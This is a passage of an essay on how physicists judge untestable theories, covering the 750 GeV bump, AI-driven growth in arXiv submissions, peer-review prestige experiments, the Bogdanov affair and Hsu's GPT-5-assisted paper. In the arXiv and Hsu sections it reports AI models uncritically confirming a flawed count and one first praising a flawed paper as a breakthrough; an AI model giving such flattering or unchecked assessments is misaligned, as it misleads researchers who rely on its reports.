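In one case, experiment did settle the matter. On 15 December 2015, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a combined energy of about 750 billion electronvolts. A new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced the extra pairs by decaying.

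According to the particle physics blog Resonaances (2016), theorists took the excess seriously because of its high local significance, which was 3.9 sigma in the ATLAS data. A chance fluctuation that large at that energy had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Combining both experiments with earlier data raised the significance to 4.4 sigma. But local significance applies to a single energy, and physicists look at many. If a bump could appear in 100 independent places, a 1-in-10,000 fluctuation would turn up in at least one of them about 1 per cent of the time, and the collider's teams run many searches.

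Theorists responded quickly. The physics blog lemeshko (2016) describes dozens of preprints arriving within hours of such an announcement, which means that their authors had written them in advance using inside information. Yirka (2016) reported in *Diphoton bump at LHC leads to generation of hundreds of theoretical papers* that journal editors had so many papers by April that they had to choose among them. In August the experiments presented new data, nearly four times as much as in all of 2015 according to Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016), and the excess was gone. By then theorists had written more than 400 papers according to CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016), or about 500 according to Commissariat (2016) in *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*.

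Physicists call this rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, tried to predict its size while it was still going on. He assumed that interest and the supply of unused ideas both decline, so that the number of new papers on day t falls roughly as 1/t. The expected total after T days is then

N(T) = a × H(bT)

where H is the harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, extended to fractions. It grows ever more slowly, like a logarithm. From the first 50 days of data Backović estimated a at 77.9 and b at 0.104 per day, which gives about 270 papers by 1 June 2016 and about 300 by 1 September.

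The true total was well above Backović's forecast. He had assumed that no important news would arrive, and his formula left out the possibility that papers attract more papers, an effect he expected to be brief. Either could explain why the forecast was too low. The totals also depend on what one counts, and Backović counted papers that cited the original announcement.

His formula fitted eight earlier episodes fairly well, though in each case he chose a and b to match the data. In one of them, the BICEP2 telescope reported in 2014 what looked like gravitational waves from cosmic inflation. About a thousand papers cited the result, and a joint analysis took some 320 days to confirm that dust in our own galaxy had added to the signal. Another episode began without any data, when Howard Georgi, who had co-created SU(5), proposed a hypothetical kind of matter called "unparticles" in 2007. Backović's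 curve for that episode levels off at about 470 papers.

Career incentives help explain the numbers. Backović thinks physicists rush out papers on new anomalies mostly out of scientific interest, but says that success in particle physics depends heavily on citations. lemeshko says such papers collect a fair number of citations whether they turn out right or wrong, and more if they appear early. According to CERN's account of the conference, everyone had felt "in their heart" that the bump was a fluctuation, while hoping otherwise. If so, physicists wrote 500 papers about a particle that few of them believed in, and counting the papers would have badly overstated how many did.

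The episode ended after eight months because the collider kept running. Nothing comparable can end the growth of a literature on quantum gravity.

### The doubling that did not happen

In February 2026, a count of hep-th papers on arXiv made it look as if AI had suddenly enlarged that literature. Woit had been wondering what would happen when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could write papers as good as the average in hep-th. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) compared matching periods of successive years and found that the number of papers had nearly doubled, but the search used the date of each paper's most recent version. After a commenter pointed this out, Woit repeated the search using the date of first submission.

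| Period, compared with a year earlier | By date of last revision | By date of first submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (+53%) | 815 to 855 (+5%) |
| January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (+73%) | 544 to 617 (+13%) |
| First half of February 2026 | 333 to 581 (+74%) | 276 to 311 (+13%) |

Each paper has one "most recent" date, which changes when the author posts a revision. If an author revises a March paper in September, it is counted in September instead of March. Most papers from the latest months have not been revised yet, so the counts for those months include both these new papers and older ones that were recently revised.

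Fowlie (2026) showed the consequence with a simulation in which nothing changes. Authors post about 250 papers every month and revise each one about six months later. If k months have passed since a given month, its apparent count is

250 × (1 + the probability that a revision takes more than k months)

This is about 500 for the current month, about 350 for six months ago and about 250 for a year ago. The chart therefore shows a doubling over the last twelve months, whatever the year. Real papers vary more, since some authors never revise, but the chart still shows a false surge.

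Chang reports in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* that an AI agent asked to check Woit's figures missed the mistake. It confirmed the figures within minutes because it had run the same search. When Chang noticed the other date option and asked for a second run, the doubling largely vanished. Fowlie adds that the AI-generated analysis treated the surge in revisions as real and speculated that authors were using AI to revise their papers. Repeating a count can confirm the arithmetic without showing that the count measures the right thing. paulgp (2026) gave the same warning about economics papers. When they were counted properly, their annual growth had risen only from 14 to 19 per cent.

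### The rise that did

By the summer there was a real increase in hep-th submissions. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit counted first submissions, leaving out cross-listings (papers filed mainly under another section), and found that the number over three months was about a third higher than in earlier years. In August it was up 49 per cent on the year before.

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, found a smaller increase: hep-th submissions rose 21.6 per cent in January to September 2026, after rising 4.3 per cent a year earlier (Contaldi 2026). The two counts differ because Contaldi included cross-listings, left out anything also listed under computer science, and averaged over months before the rise became steep. Contaldi also fitted a steady growth rate to the monthly numbers, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays, and looked for the month when a change in that rate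 would best fit the data. For hep-th this was December 2025, give or take a month.

The timing of the 2026 increase in arXiv submissions suggests that AI contributed to it, since AI companies had released models built for long autonomous work in the last quarter of 2025. Outside computer science, submissions had grown by about 8 per cent a year from 2022 to late 2025, roughly as fast as they always had, although chatbots were already in wide use. The 2026 increase was largest in mathematics, where monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. It was generally larger in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk.

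Particle physics offers a closer comparison, because theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. While growth in theory papers jumped, growth in papers on particle experiments slowed from 13.8 to 10.6 per cent. But measured against their own earlier trends, both were about 15 per cent higher than expected, so the contrast depends on the method. (The figure for experiments is much less certain, because their numbers fluctuate more.)

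Contaldi also found that papers with a single author rose 70 per cent in mathematics and 71 per cent in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. One would expect this if AI now does work that used to need a collaborator, though Contaldi did not examine single-author papers in hep-th separately. The study is itself an example of how quickly such papers can now be produced. An AI agent gathered the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interactions from Contaldi.

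These counts don't identify the papers that AI helped to write. In a quick look at the hep-th submissions, Woit saw relatively few that openly relied on AI-generated results. In mathematics, by contrast, 25 per cent of preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April (Abrishami 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

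Authors who don't mention AI may still have used it. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates from word use that 87 per cent of astronomy papers in the first half of 2026 show traces of a language model, up from 20 per cent in 2024. This includes papers in which a model only corrected the grammar of one section. Some leading theorists acknowledge such help. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Witten has credited Anthropic's Claude Opus in recent papers and that Maldacena has thanked OpenAI's models in two.

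The cause of the rise in hep-th therefore has to be inferred from the timing and from the pattern across fields, and AI is by far the most likely explanation. The number of physicists is also growing, particularly in China, but not suddenly, and Contaldi knows of no other change that would have affected formal fields at the same time. The growth had not stopped by autumn. ArXiv as a whole received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), even though it had just limited each submitter to two a month.

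The counts don't measure quality. Woit thought the August papers were, if anything, less interesting than before. Kevin Zhou, commenting under the February post, said a local journal club was struggling to find new papers worth discussing. These are impressions, and the people reporting them already expected a flood of papers. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields from before and after late 2025 are no longer comparable. A committee that compares physicists or programmes by output may now be partly measuring how easily AI can do their kind of calculation.

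### More papers, and prose that means less

The most detailed study of individual authors covers an earlier generation of AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv and two other servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with the originals. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of their first detectably AI-assisted abstract, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adopters posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, and 53 and 60 per cent more on the other two servers.

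The adoption dates were a problem here too. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) pointed out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that authors who write more are more likely to be detected. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, it flags at least one of n papers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, an author has a 10 per cent chance of being counted as an adopter in a month with one paper, and a 41 per cent chance in a month with five. The month before adoption must contain no flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Normal output afterwards looks like an increase by comparison.

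Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with meaningless ones. Flagging papers at random produced most of the apparent gain, and flagging abstracts that contained words such as "data" or "paper" produced all of it. In the simplest case, the false gain is a factor of 1/(1 − p), regardless of how productive the authors are.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, agreed that the problem was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. Their detector had flagged about 15 per cent of papers, which by the formula would create a false rise of about 17 per cent. When they compared it with a random detector set to the same rate, adopters' output was still about 13 per cent higher. A more conservative comparison, which included future adopters in the control group, reduced the difference to about 7 per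 cent. They do not claim that AI caused even this, since people may start using AI when they are about to write more. It seems safest to conclude that early chatbot use was associated with a modest increase in output, well below the original figure.

Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about writing matters more for judging theories. They measured how complex each abstract was with the Flesch reading-ease formula, which uses sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough sign of quality, they checked whether each preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they had no detectable AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference.

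Complex, polished prose used to be some evidence that a paper was credible, because writing it took effort and command of the subject. It became weaker evidence once a machine could produce it for any text. The reversal may instead have happened because referees recognised and disliked AI-sounding prose, and marked those papers down whatever their content. Publication is also an imperfect measure of truth for a theory that nobody can test, since referees can check only its reasoning and judge its interest. But hep-th readers cannot rely on experiments to expose a well-written paper with little substance, so losing this evidence may harm them more than it harms other scientists.

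Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and referees, with more papers to read and writing that is less useful for judging them, will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would strengthen the Matthew effect, but they did not measure whether it happens. Their citation data point slightly the other way. After adopting AI, authors cited books more often, the papers they cited were on average about four and a half months newer, and the works they cited had about 2 per cent fewer citations.

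## Experiments and hoaxes that test the effect of prestige and mathematics

Several experiments have measured how much a name alone can change an expert's verdict, which matters if editors and referees do come to rely more on reputation.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to referee the paper, which was not online in any form. The manuscript gave Smith's name, Inoua's or none. Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute, so its name could not explain any difference in the responses.

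Some of the invitations also named an author. Of the people who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to referee when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named no author and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Referees who choose a paper because of its author may judge it differently, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from people whose invitations named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
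|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

The odds of avoiding a "reject" were about 6.5 times as high under Smith's name as under Inoua's. That first verdict matters because the journal had eventually published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision. Referees who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions and that the figures were appropriate, although the data and figures were the same. Referees with more citations of their own were just as easily swayed by the name.

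A laureate's name may be real evidence of a paper's quality, since laureates' papers are probably better on average, but the editor already knows the name and needs the referee for a separate opinion. If two referees judge independently, the rates in the table imply a 27 per cent chance that neither will recommend rejecting the anonymous paper, and a 60 per cent chance for the same paper under Smith's name. Much of the agreement the editor sees in the second case would come from the name.

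The experiment used only one paper, and the gap in prominence between Smith and Inoua was about as wide as possible. A professor and a postdoctoral researcher would probably differ less. Inoua's disadvantage also shrank in the version closest to ordinary refereeing, where both the invitation and the paper named him. The reviewers who accepted that invitation were milder, and their ratings were no longer significantly worse than those of the anonymous paper, though Smith's advantage remained.

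### Famous names at a conference

Most journals in the natural sciences use single-blind review, in which referees know who wrote the paper but authors do not know who the referees are. In double-blind review neither side knows. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split the referees at random into a single-blind group and a double-blind group and assigned two referees from each group to each of 500 papers, though a few reports never arrived.

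Referees who could see names were more likely to favour papers by well-known authors, after allowing for the scores that the blind referees gave. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. For a paper with a 30 per cent chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise the chance to about 41 per cent, and a top company to about 47 per cent. Referees who could see names also volunteered to review fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9 for the blind referees, and slightly preferred papers from top universities and companies.

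These effects are much smaller than the one Huber and colleagues found, and they may be partly spurious. The analysis judged a paper's quality by two blind referees' scores, and such scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors did write better papers, so crude a measure would miss part of the difference, and the analysis would attribute that part to their names. But both groups of referees read manuscripts with no names on them, and those who were shown the names saw them only in the conference's software. Tomkins and colleagues think this more likely hid some of the effect than inflated it.

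Earlier trials give mixed results. In the best known, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published psychology papers, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and sent each paper back to the journal that had published it. Three were recognised. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. This is weak evidence about prestige because there was no comparison group. If the journals rejected 80 per cent of submissions more or less at random, they would reject at least eight out of nine about 44 per cent of the time. Rebecca Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review* did have a comparison group. It randomly assigned 1,498 papers to referees who were told who had written them or to referees who were not. Authors at the top and bottom universities did about equally well either way, while those at middling ones did better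 when referees knew who they were. An orthopaedics journal, by contrast, sent referees an invented study, showing some of them the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Those referees were significantly more favourable than the ones who saw no names.

In a newer comparison described in Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), hiding authors' names reduced the advantage of prestige by less than the researchers had hoped. Referees also disagreed more about the same paper when they could not see the author. Some of the agreement between referees who could see the author therefore seems to have come from that shared cue, so agreement may be weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks.

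*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, tested whether seeing names helps referees judge better. Referees who could see names (single-blind review) favoured papers with more senior co-authors, but scores from the two systems were about equally good at predicting whether a submission was eventually published. Journal referees often see names too, so if names influenced their decisions, the single-blind scores should have looked more predictive than they were, yet they still had no clear advantage. The two systems also shared only 40 per cent of their top-rated submissions, which the experimenters attributed partly to chance. With that much noise in the ratings, a name can easily decide a borderline case.

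### A meaningless equation

Mathematics is a different kind of cue, because a reader with the right training can check it. The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson had moved into social science and thought that people there often admired equations they did not understand. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 Americans online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from good journals, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had a sentence added at the end about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could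 stand for.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The equation impressed people who had little training in mathematics and had no detectable effect on those who probably had more. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson cites a similar result from 2008, in which adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

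The samples are small. The results for the science group are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. Only 12 per cent of the readers had a doctorate, and Eriksson did not test whether training in mathematics made the difference.

The result suggests that outsiders, including people in other fields who help decide on funding and jobs, may give string theory extra credit for mathematics they cannot follow. It is weaker evidence about physicists, who can tell a meaningless equation from a real one. String theory's equations are meaningful, and physicists have to judge how much correct mathematics counts towards a theory's being true of the world. The experiment did not test that judgment.

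### Beauty as a sign of truth

In 2008 the psychologist Rolf Reber and two colleagues showed people additions made of dot patterns instead of numerals and asked them to judge quickly whether each was correct. People accepted more of the sums, both correct and incorrect, when the patterns were symmetrical, so symmetry was not simply making the dots easier to count.

In other experiments, a statement's wording or appearance affected whether people believed it. In 1999 Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print stood out clearly from the background. The following year Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh reported that people thought unfamiliar proverbs more accurate when they rhymed. The effect shrank when the experimenters told people to separate the poetry from the content.

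Psychologists explain these results by processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. People seem to treat ease as a sign of truth, and familiarity makes things easier to take in. If theorists work the same way, someone who has used a theory's equations for twenty years may find them more beautiful and more convincing partly because of that practice. That would help explain why string theorists and their critics disagree about whether string theory is beautiful. But the participants in these experiments made quick judgements about small matters, while a theorist has years to notice a mistake.

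In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, Sabine Hossenfelder argues that theorists have preferred simple, natural and elegant ideas, and that for decades these preferences have produced predictions that experiments have not confirmed, including grand unification and supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider. In her view, physicists learned their idea of beauty from theories that worked in the past, and nothing guarantees that the next one will resemble them. She also thinks that theory has advanced by resolving real contradictions, as the Higgs mechanism did, rather than by tidying up equations that looked ugly but worked.

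The best reply is that theorists' taste is useful because they learn it from past theories. Weinberg compared a physicist's sense of beauty to that of a horse trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful. The trainer has seen many horses run, so the judgement contains information about which ones win. The philosopher James McAllister similarly argued in 1996 that scientists come to see the features of their successful theories as beautiful. Symmetry has led to some striking successes. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetrical arrangement of the known particles to predict a missing one, the omega-minus, and experimenters found it two years later.

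The reply works as long as races continue to test the trainer's judgment. A trainer who had not seen a race for forty years and now judged horses for a longer, steeper course would deserve less trust. Physicists who judge theories of quantum gravity are in that position, because its distinctive effects appear at energies far above those at which they acquired their taste.

Hossenfelder's list of failures also has a weakness. If theorists develop only the ideas they find beautiful, every failed theory will be beautiful, whether or not beauty helps, and most new theories fail anyway. We would need to know how often ugly theories pass their tests to tell whether beautiful theories are more likely to be true, and physicists have built few experiments to test theories that nobody liked. The failures do show that beauty is far from enough to make a theory true. Hossenfelder's advice to look for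 contradictions is better supported, because it fits the difference between the Higgs mechanism and supersymmetry.

### The Bogdanov affair

In October 2002 physicists began forwarding an email which said that Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who presented science programmes on television, had published meaningless papers on quantum gravity as a hoax. This looked similar to what the physicist Alan Sokal had done in 1996, when he placed a deliberately absurd article in a journal of cultural studies. Igor indignantly denied the hoax in The Register's *Bogdanov brothers deny bogosity* (2002). John Baez, who devised the crackpot index and had spread the story online, came to think a deliberate hoax unlikely, because the affair had humiliated the brothers too much.

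The papers were about the initial singularity, the state of infinite density from which the universe began according to general relativity. The brothers argued that space and time were in thermal equilibrium at the Planck scale, and that at zero size, time turned into a fourth dimension of space. Igor wrote in one paper that ordinary mechanics cannot explain Foucault's pendulum, whose plane of swing slowly turns as the Earth rotates, and that this plane is aligned with the initial singularity. In *The Bogdanoff Affair*, Baez (2010) points out that the pendulum is a standard textbook exercise, and that nothing can be aligned with the Big Bang because it happened everywhere.

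At least five journals published this work, including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*, and some of the papers were nearly identical. Baez's *The Bogdanov Affair* (2004) collects several referees' reports. Two of them mostly summarised the paper and corrected spelling and style, though the one for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* also asked for many clarifications. In another report, Eli Hawkins recommended that a different journal reject a paper whose main result was that the early universe satisfied a certain mathematical condition because it was in equilibrium. Hawkins explained that for a quantum system this condition is the definition of equilibrium, and that the paper had left out the hard part, identifying the system.

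The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in mathematics in 1999 with the lowest passing grade, and failed Igor on the same day. The examiners agreed to pass Igor if he published three refereed papers, so the journals' mistakes became part of the evidence for the doctorate he received in 2002. Roman Jackiw, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who approved Igor's thesis, told the New York Times that it "showed some originality and some familiarity with the jargon". Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later withdrew his opinion and said he had read the thesis quickly and indulgently.

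Most physicists who read the papers closely had no trouble judging them. Gross, Rovelli and Smolin, who disagreed about string theory, all dismissed them as nonsense. The editorial board of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* had agreed in September 2002, before the rumour began, that the journal should not have published the Bogdanovs' paper. Woit's *Bogdanov Update* (2010) quotes a report commissioned by France's national research centre, the CNRS, which judged the value of Igor's thesis to be nil.

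The press gave a different impression. Overbye's (2002) New York Times article, *French Physicists' Cosmic Theory Creates a Big Bang of Its Own*, reported that scientists were debating whether the brothers were geniuses or out of their depth. In *Half Full or Half Empty?* (2002), Distler blamed this on the convention that a newspaper story must have two sides. He was partly right, but journalists did not invent the disagreement, since respectable physicists had signed the favourable reports.

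In *Bogdanovs Gain a New Supporter*, Woit called the affair strong evidence that the refereeing system in theoretical physics had broken down. The published papers alone can't establish that, because they don't show how often referees catch such work. If each journal accepted a meaningless paper one time in ten, an author who tried ten journals would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Frank Wilczek, who had recently taken over as editor of *Annals of Physics*, also gave a reason specific to that journal, saying that its standards had slipped during a previous editor's illness.

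The Bogdanov affair shows that a respected journal can publish work on the early universe that has no content, and that a university can even award a doctorate for it. But publication led few physicists to trust the papers. The brothers had not posted them on arXiv, where their colleagues would have looked for new work, and by 2007 other physicists had cited them only twice. The affair also reveals little about string theory, because the papers borrowed some of its vocabulary but had little to do with it.

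### From finance to quantum gravity

None of the controlled trials used referees in quantum gravity, so applying their results to that field takes some guesswork. Laypeople may be easier to impress, which is a concern with Eriksson's readers and the experiments on symmetry and rhyme, but not with Huber and colleagues' referees, who had all published in journals of finance or closely related fields. Expertise seems to protect people when they can check the thing directly, as a scientist can check an equation. It seems to protect them less against the influence of a name on judgements that no calculation settles, such as whether a result is interesting or an assumption is plausible.

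Referees of a quantum gravity paper have to judge both its derivation and its starting assumptions. They can check the derivation, and a wrong sign is an error whoever wrote it. Whether the assumptions hold in nature is a matter of opinion, and the harder they are to test by experiment, the more the author's reputation can influence that opinion. A famous name should therefore help a speculative premise much more than a faulty calculation. This is a prediction, and it assumes that referees check the derivation, which the Bogdanov papers show they do not always do.

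Testing it would be difficult. Huber and colleagues depended on a paper that nobody could find online, whereas theorists usually post theirs on arXiv under their own names before any referee sees them. Removing the name from the manuscript may not be enough either, because the most prestigious authors in a small field are also the easiest to recognise. Tomkins and colleagues describe software that could identify who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time when the author had published at least a hundred papers.

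## Two physics papers with AI contributions and how they were received

In late 2025, the established journal *Physics Letters B* published a paper on quantum theory whose author credited its main idea to an AI model. A year later, a far more ambitious paper, on quantum gravity, appeared on arXiv with calculations and proofs that its author had developed using a newer model. Executives at OpenAI, which makes both models, promoted both papers. Other physicists soon found a basic mistake in the earlier paper and gaps in the central argument of the later one.

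### An idea from GPT-5

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, announced the earlier paper in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. He thought it was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, in this case GPT-5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and another of its executives, Mark Chen, shared the news. In November the company had released *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies that includes some rediscoveries of known results.

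*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) is about nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the law for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed versions in which it does. Within two years Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that such a theory would let people send messages faster than light, which relativity forbids.

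To see how, suppose that Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of particles whose spins always come out opposite when both measure along the same axis. Suppose also that each spin turns about the vertical axis at a speed proportional to its vertical component, and that upward and downward spins turn in opposite directions. If Alice leaves her particles alone, Bob's have no average vertical spin and do not turn, and he gets each result half the time when he measures along any horizontal axis. If Alice measures hers along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, Bob's spins line up with that axis, half pointing one way and half the other. The two halves turn in opposite directions, and after a quarter-turn they lean to the same side. If Bob then measures along the horizontal axis at right angles to Alice's, he gets one of the two results about 85 per cent of the time, so he can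 tell at once that she has measured her particles.

More recently, David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a nonlinear theory meant to avoid this, in which the law at each point depends only on events that could have influenced that point at the speed of light or slower. Hsu wanted a way to check whether such theories are consistent with relativity. He had been asking several AI models about a paper he co-wrote in 2014, and he steered GPT-5 towards the quantum state of a whole field. GPT-5 then suggested using an old formulation of quantum field theory named after Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger.

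The formulation deals with the fact that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so there are many ways to slice spacetime into successive moments. A theorist can push a slice forward a little at one place, x, and then at another, y. If x and y are too far apart for light to pass between them, the order must not matter:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state on the slice, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of pushing the slice forward at x, and the square brackets mean the difference between the two orders. When the law depends on the state, the condition gains extra terms, because a push at y can change the law at x. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally violate the condition and so conflict with relativity.

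Hsu used GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, with one model proposing each step and a separate one checking it for errors. He wrote in his announcement that he used them extensively to "perform calculations, find errors, and generate the finished paper". In the physics paper's acknowledgements he described a smaller role, writing that he used them "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". Someone who read only that paper would not learn that GPT-5 supplied the idea.

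### A test for the wrong property

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He first complained that the paper was unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier, but wrote that he had no reason to think the paper was wrong. He updated the post on 7 December 2025, after looking more closely and finding that the test did not do what Hsu said it did.

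Oppenheim's *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated two days later, explains the mistake. In a nonlocal theory, the law at one point depends directly on conditions at other points. Oppenheim applied the test to both linear and nonlinear theories and found that the results depended on whether the theory was local.

| Theory | Local? | Linear? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
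| Ordinary quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear theory with nonlocal terms | No | Yes | No |
| Weinberg's proposal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's proposal | No | No | No |

Weinberg's proposal passes GPT-5's test, although Gisin and Polchinski had ruled it out. Their argument depends on entanglement, the link between Alice's and Bob's particles, and on what happens when Alice or Bob makes a measurement, but the test includes neither.

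Hsu noticed that Weinberg's proposal passes if measurements at distant points do not interfere, a property called microcausality. He argued that nonlinear laws would destroy microcausality over time, so the proposal would fail. Lajos Diósi's *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) rejects that argument. In the standard form of the theory, the fields evolve under the ordinary linear law and keep microcausality, and the extra terms in Hsu's condition are zero. Diósi adds that Hsu relied on his own earlier result about a nonlinearity that was already nonlocal. He also notes that semiclassical gravity, which keeps gravity classical but lets it respond to quantum matter, could not be consistent if Hsu were right.

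Oppenheim says that Weinberg's proposal violates relativity, while Diósi says that its equations still respect relativity's freedom to choose the slices, even though effects can travel faster than light. Either way, Hsu's condition cannot detect the problem. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) was treating the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition as rebutted.

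### Hsu's reply and what survives

Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post, asking whether Oppenheim thought Kaplan and Rajendran's theory escapes the old argument, as its inventors believe it does. The theory fails the new condition, and Hsu suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim realised. He added that physicists were still proposing nonlinear theories, so the question was worth another look. His reply fairly answers the complaint that the problem was old, but it does not address the confusion between nonlinear and nonlocal.

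The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri took a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He accepts Oppenheim's point about locality but thinks that ruling out Kaplan and Rajendran's theory was a valid unsolved problem. He says that theory's failure may be the paper's most important result, and that he would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with GPT-5's idea. Oppenheim gives the result less weight because he believes the old argument already covers that theory.

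Kajuri also found that GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant 1999 paper by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which has more than a hundred citations. They showed that, when space has more than one dimension, the evolution of a quantum field between two arbitrary slices generally cannot be represented in the usual space of states. This could undermine the formulation on which Hsu's whole paper rests. Hsu answered that their result concerns large changes of slice, whereas his condition compares tiny ones. His answer seems reasonable, though Kajuri was unsure whether the approach could survive.

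Oppenheim gave the paper to three other AI models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they also missed the main mistake until he pointed them towards it. Gemini's first response called the paper a breakthrough, but its assessment changed when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1's response correctly stated that the paper contributed nothing new. These models are now a year old, but their failure suggests why Hsu's system of proposing and checking did not catch the mistake. Models trained on much the same literature can miss the same mistakes, which makes agreement between them weak evidence.

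In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit compared the paper with those of the Bogdanov brothers. Experts could see at once that the Bogdanovs' work was nonsense, but this paper is "not obviously nonsense", and a specialist needs some effort to find its flaws. A commenter there remarked that five pages of correct mathematics on an obscure subject once showed that the author was a trained expert who basically understood it. Sabine Hossenfelder thought "nonsense" was too harsh. She said that papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics confuse such terms all the time, and doubted that GPT-5's work was worse than the average publication in the field.

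Hsu warned that even experts can miss the AI's mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Two months after Oppenheim's criticism, Hsu repeated in his Spectator article *How useful is AI for research?* (2026) that he had published the first paper of its kind, and he compared AI to a brilliant but unreliable colleague.

### Quantum gravity from light cones

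Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a theorist at Stanford University, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) on 25 November. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in the four dimensions we observe, without strings. It leaves out matter and the other forces.

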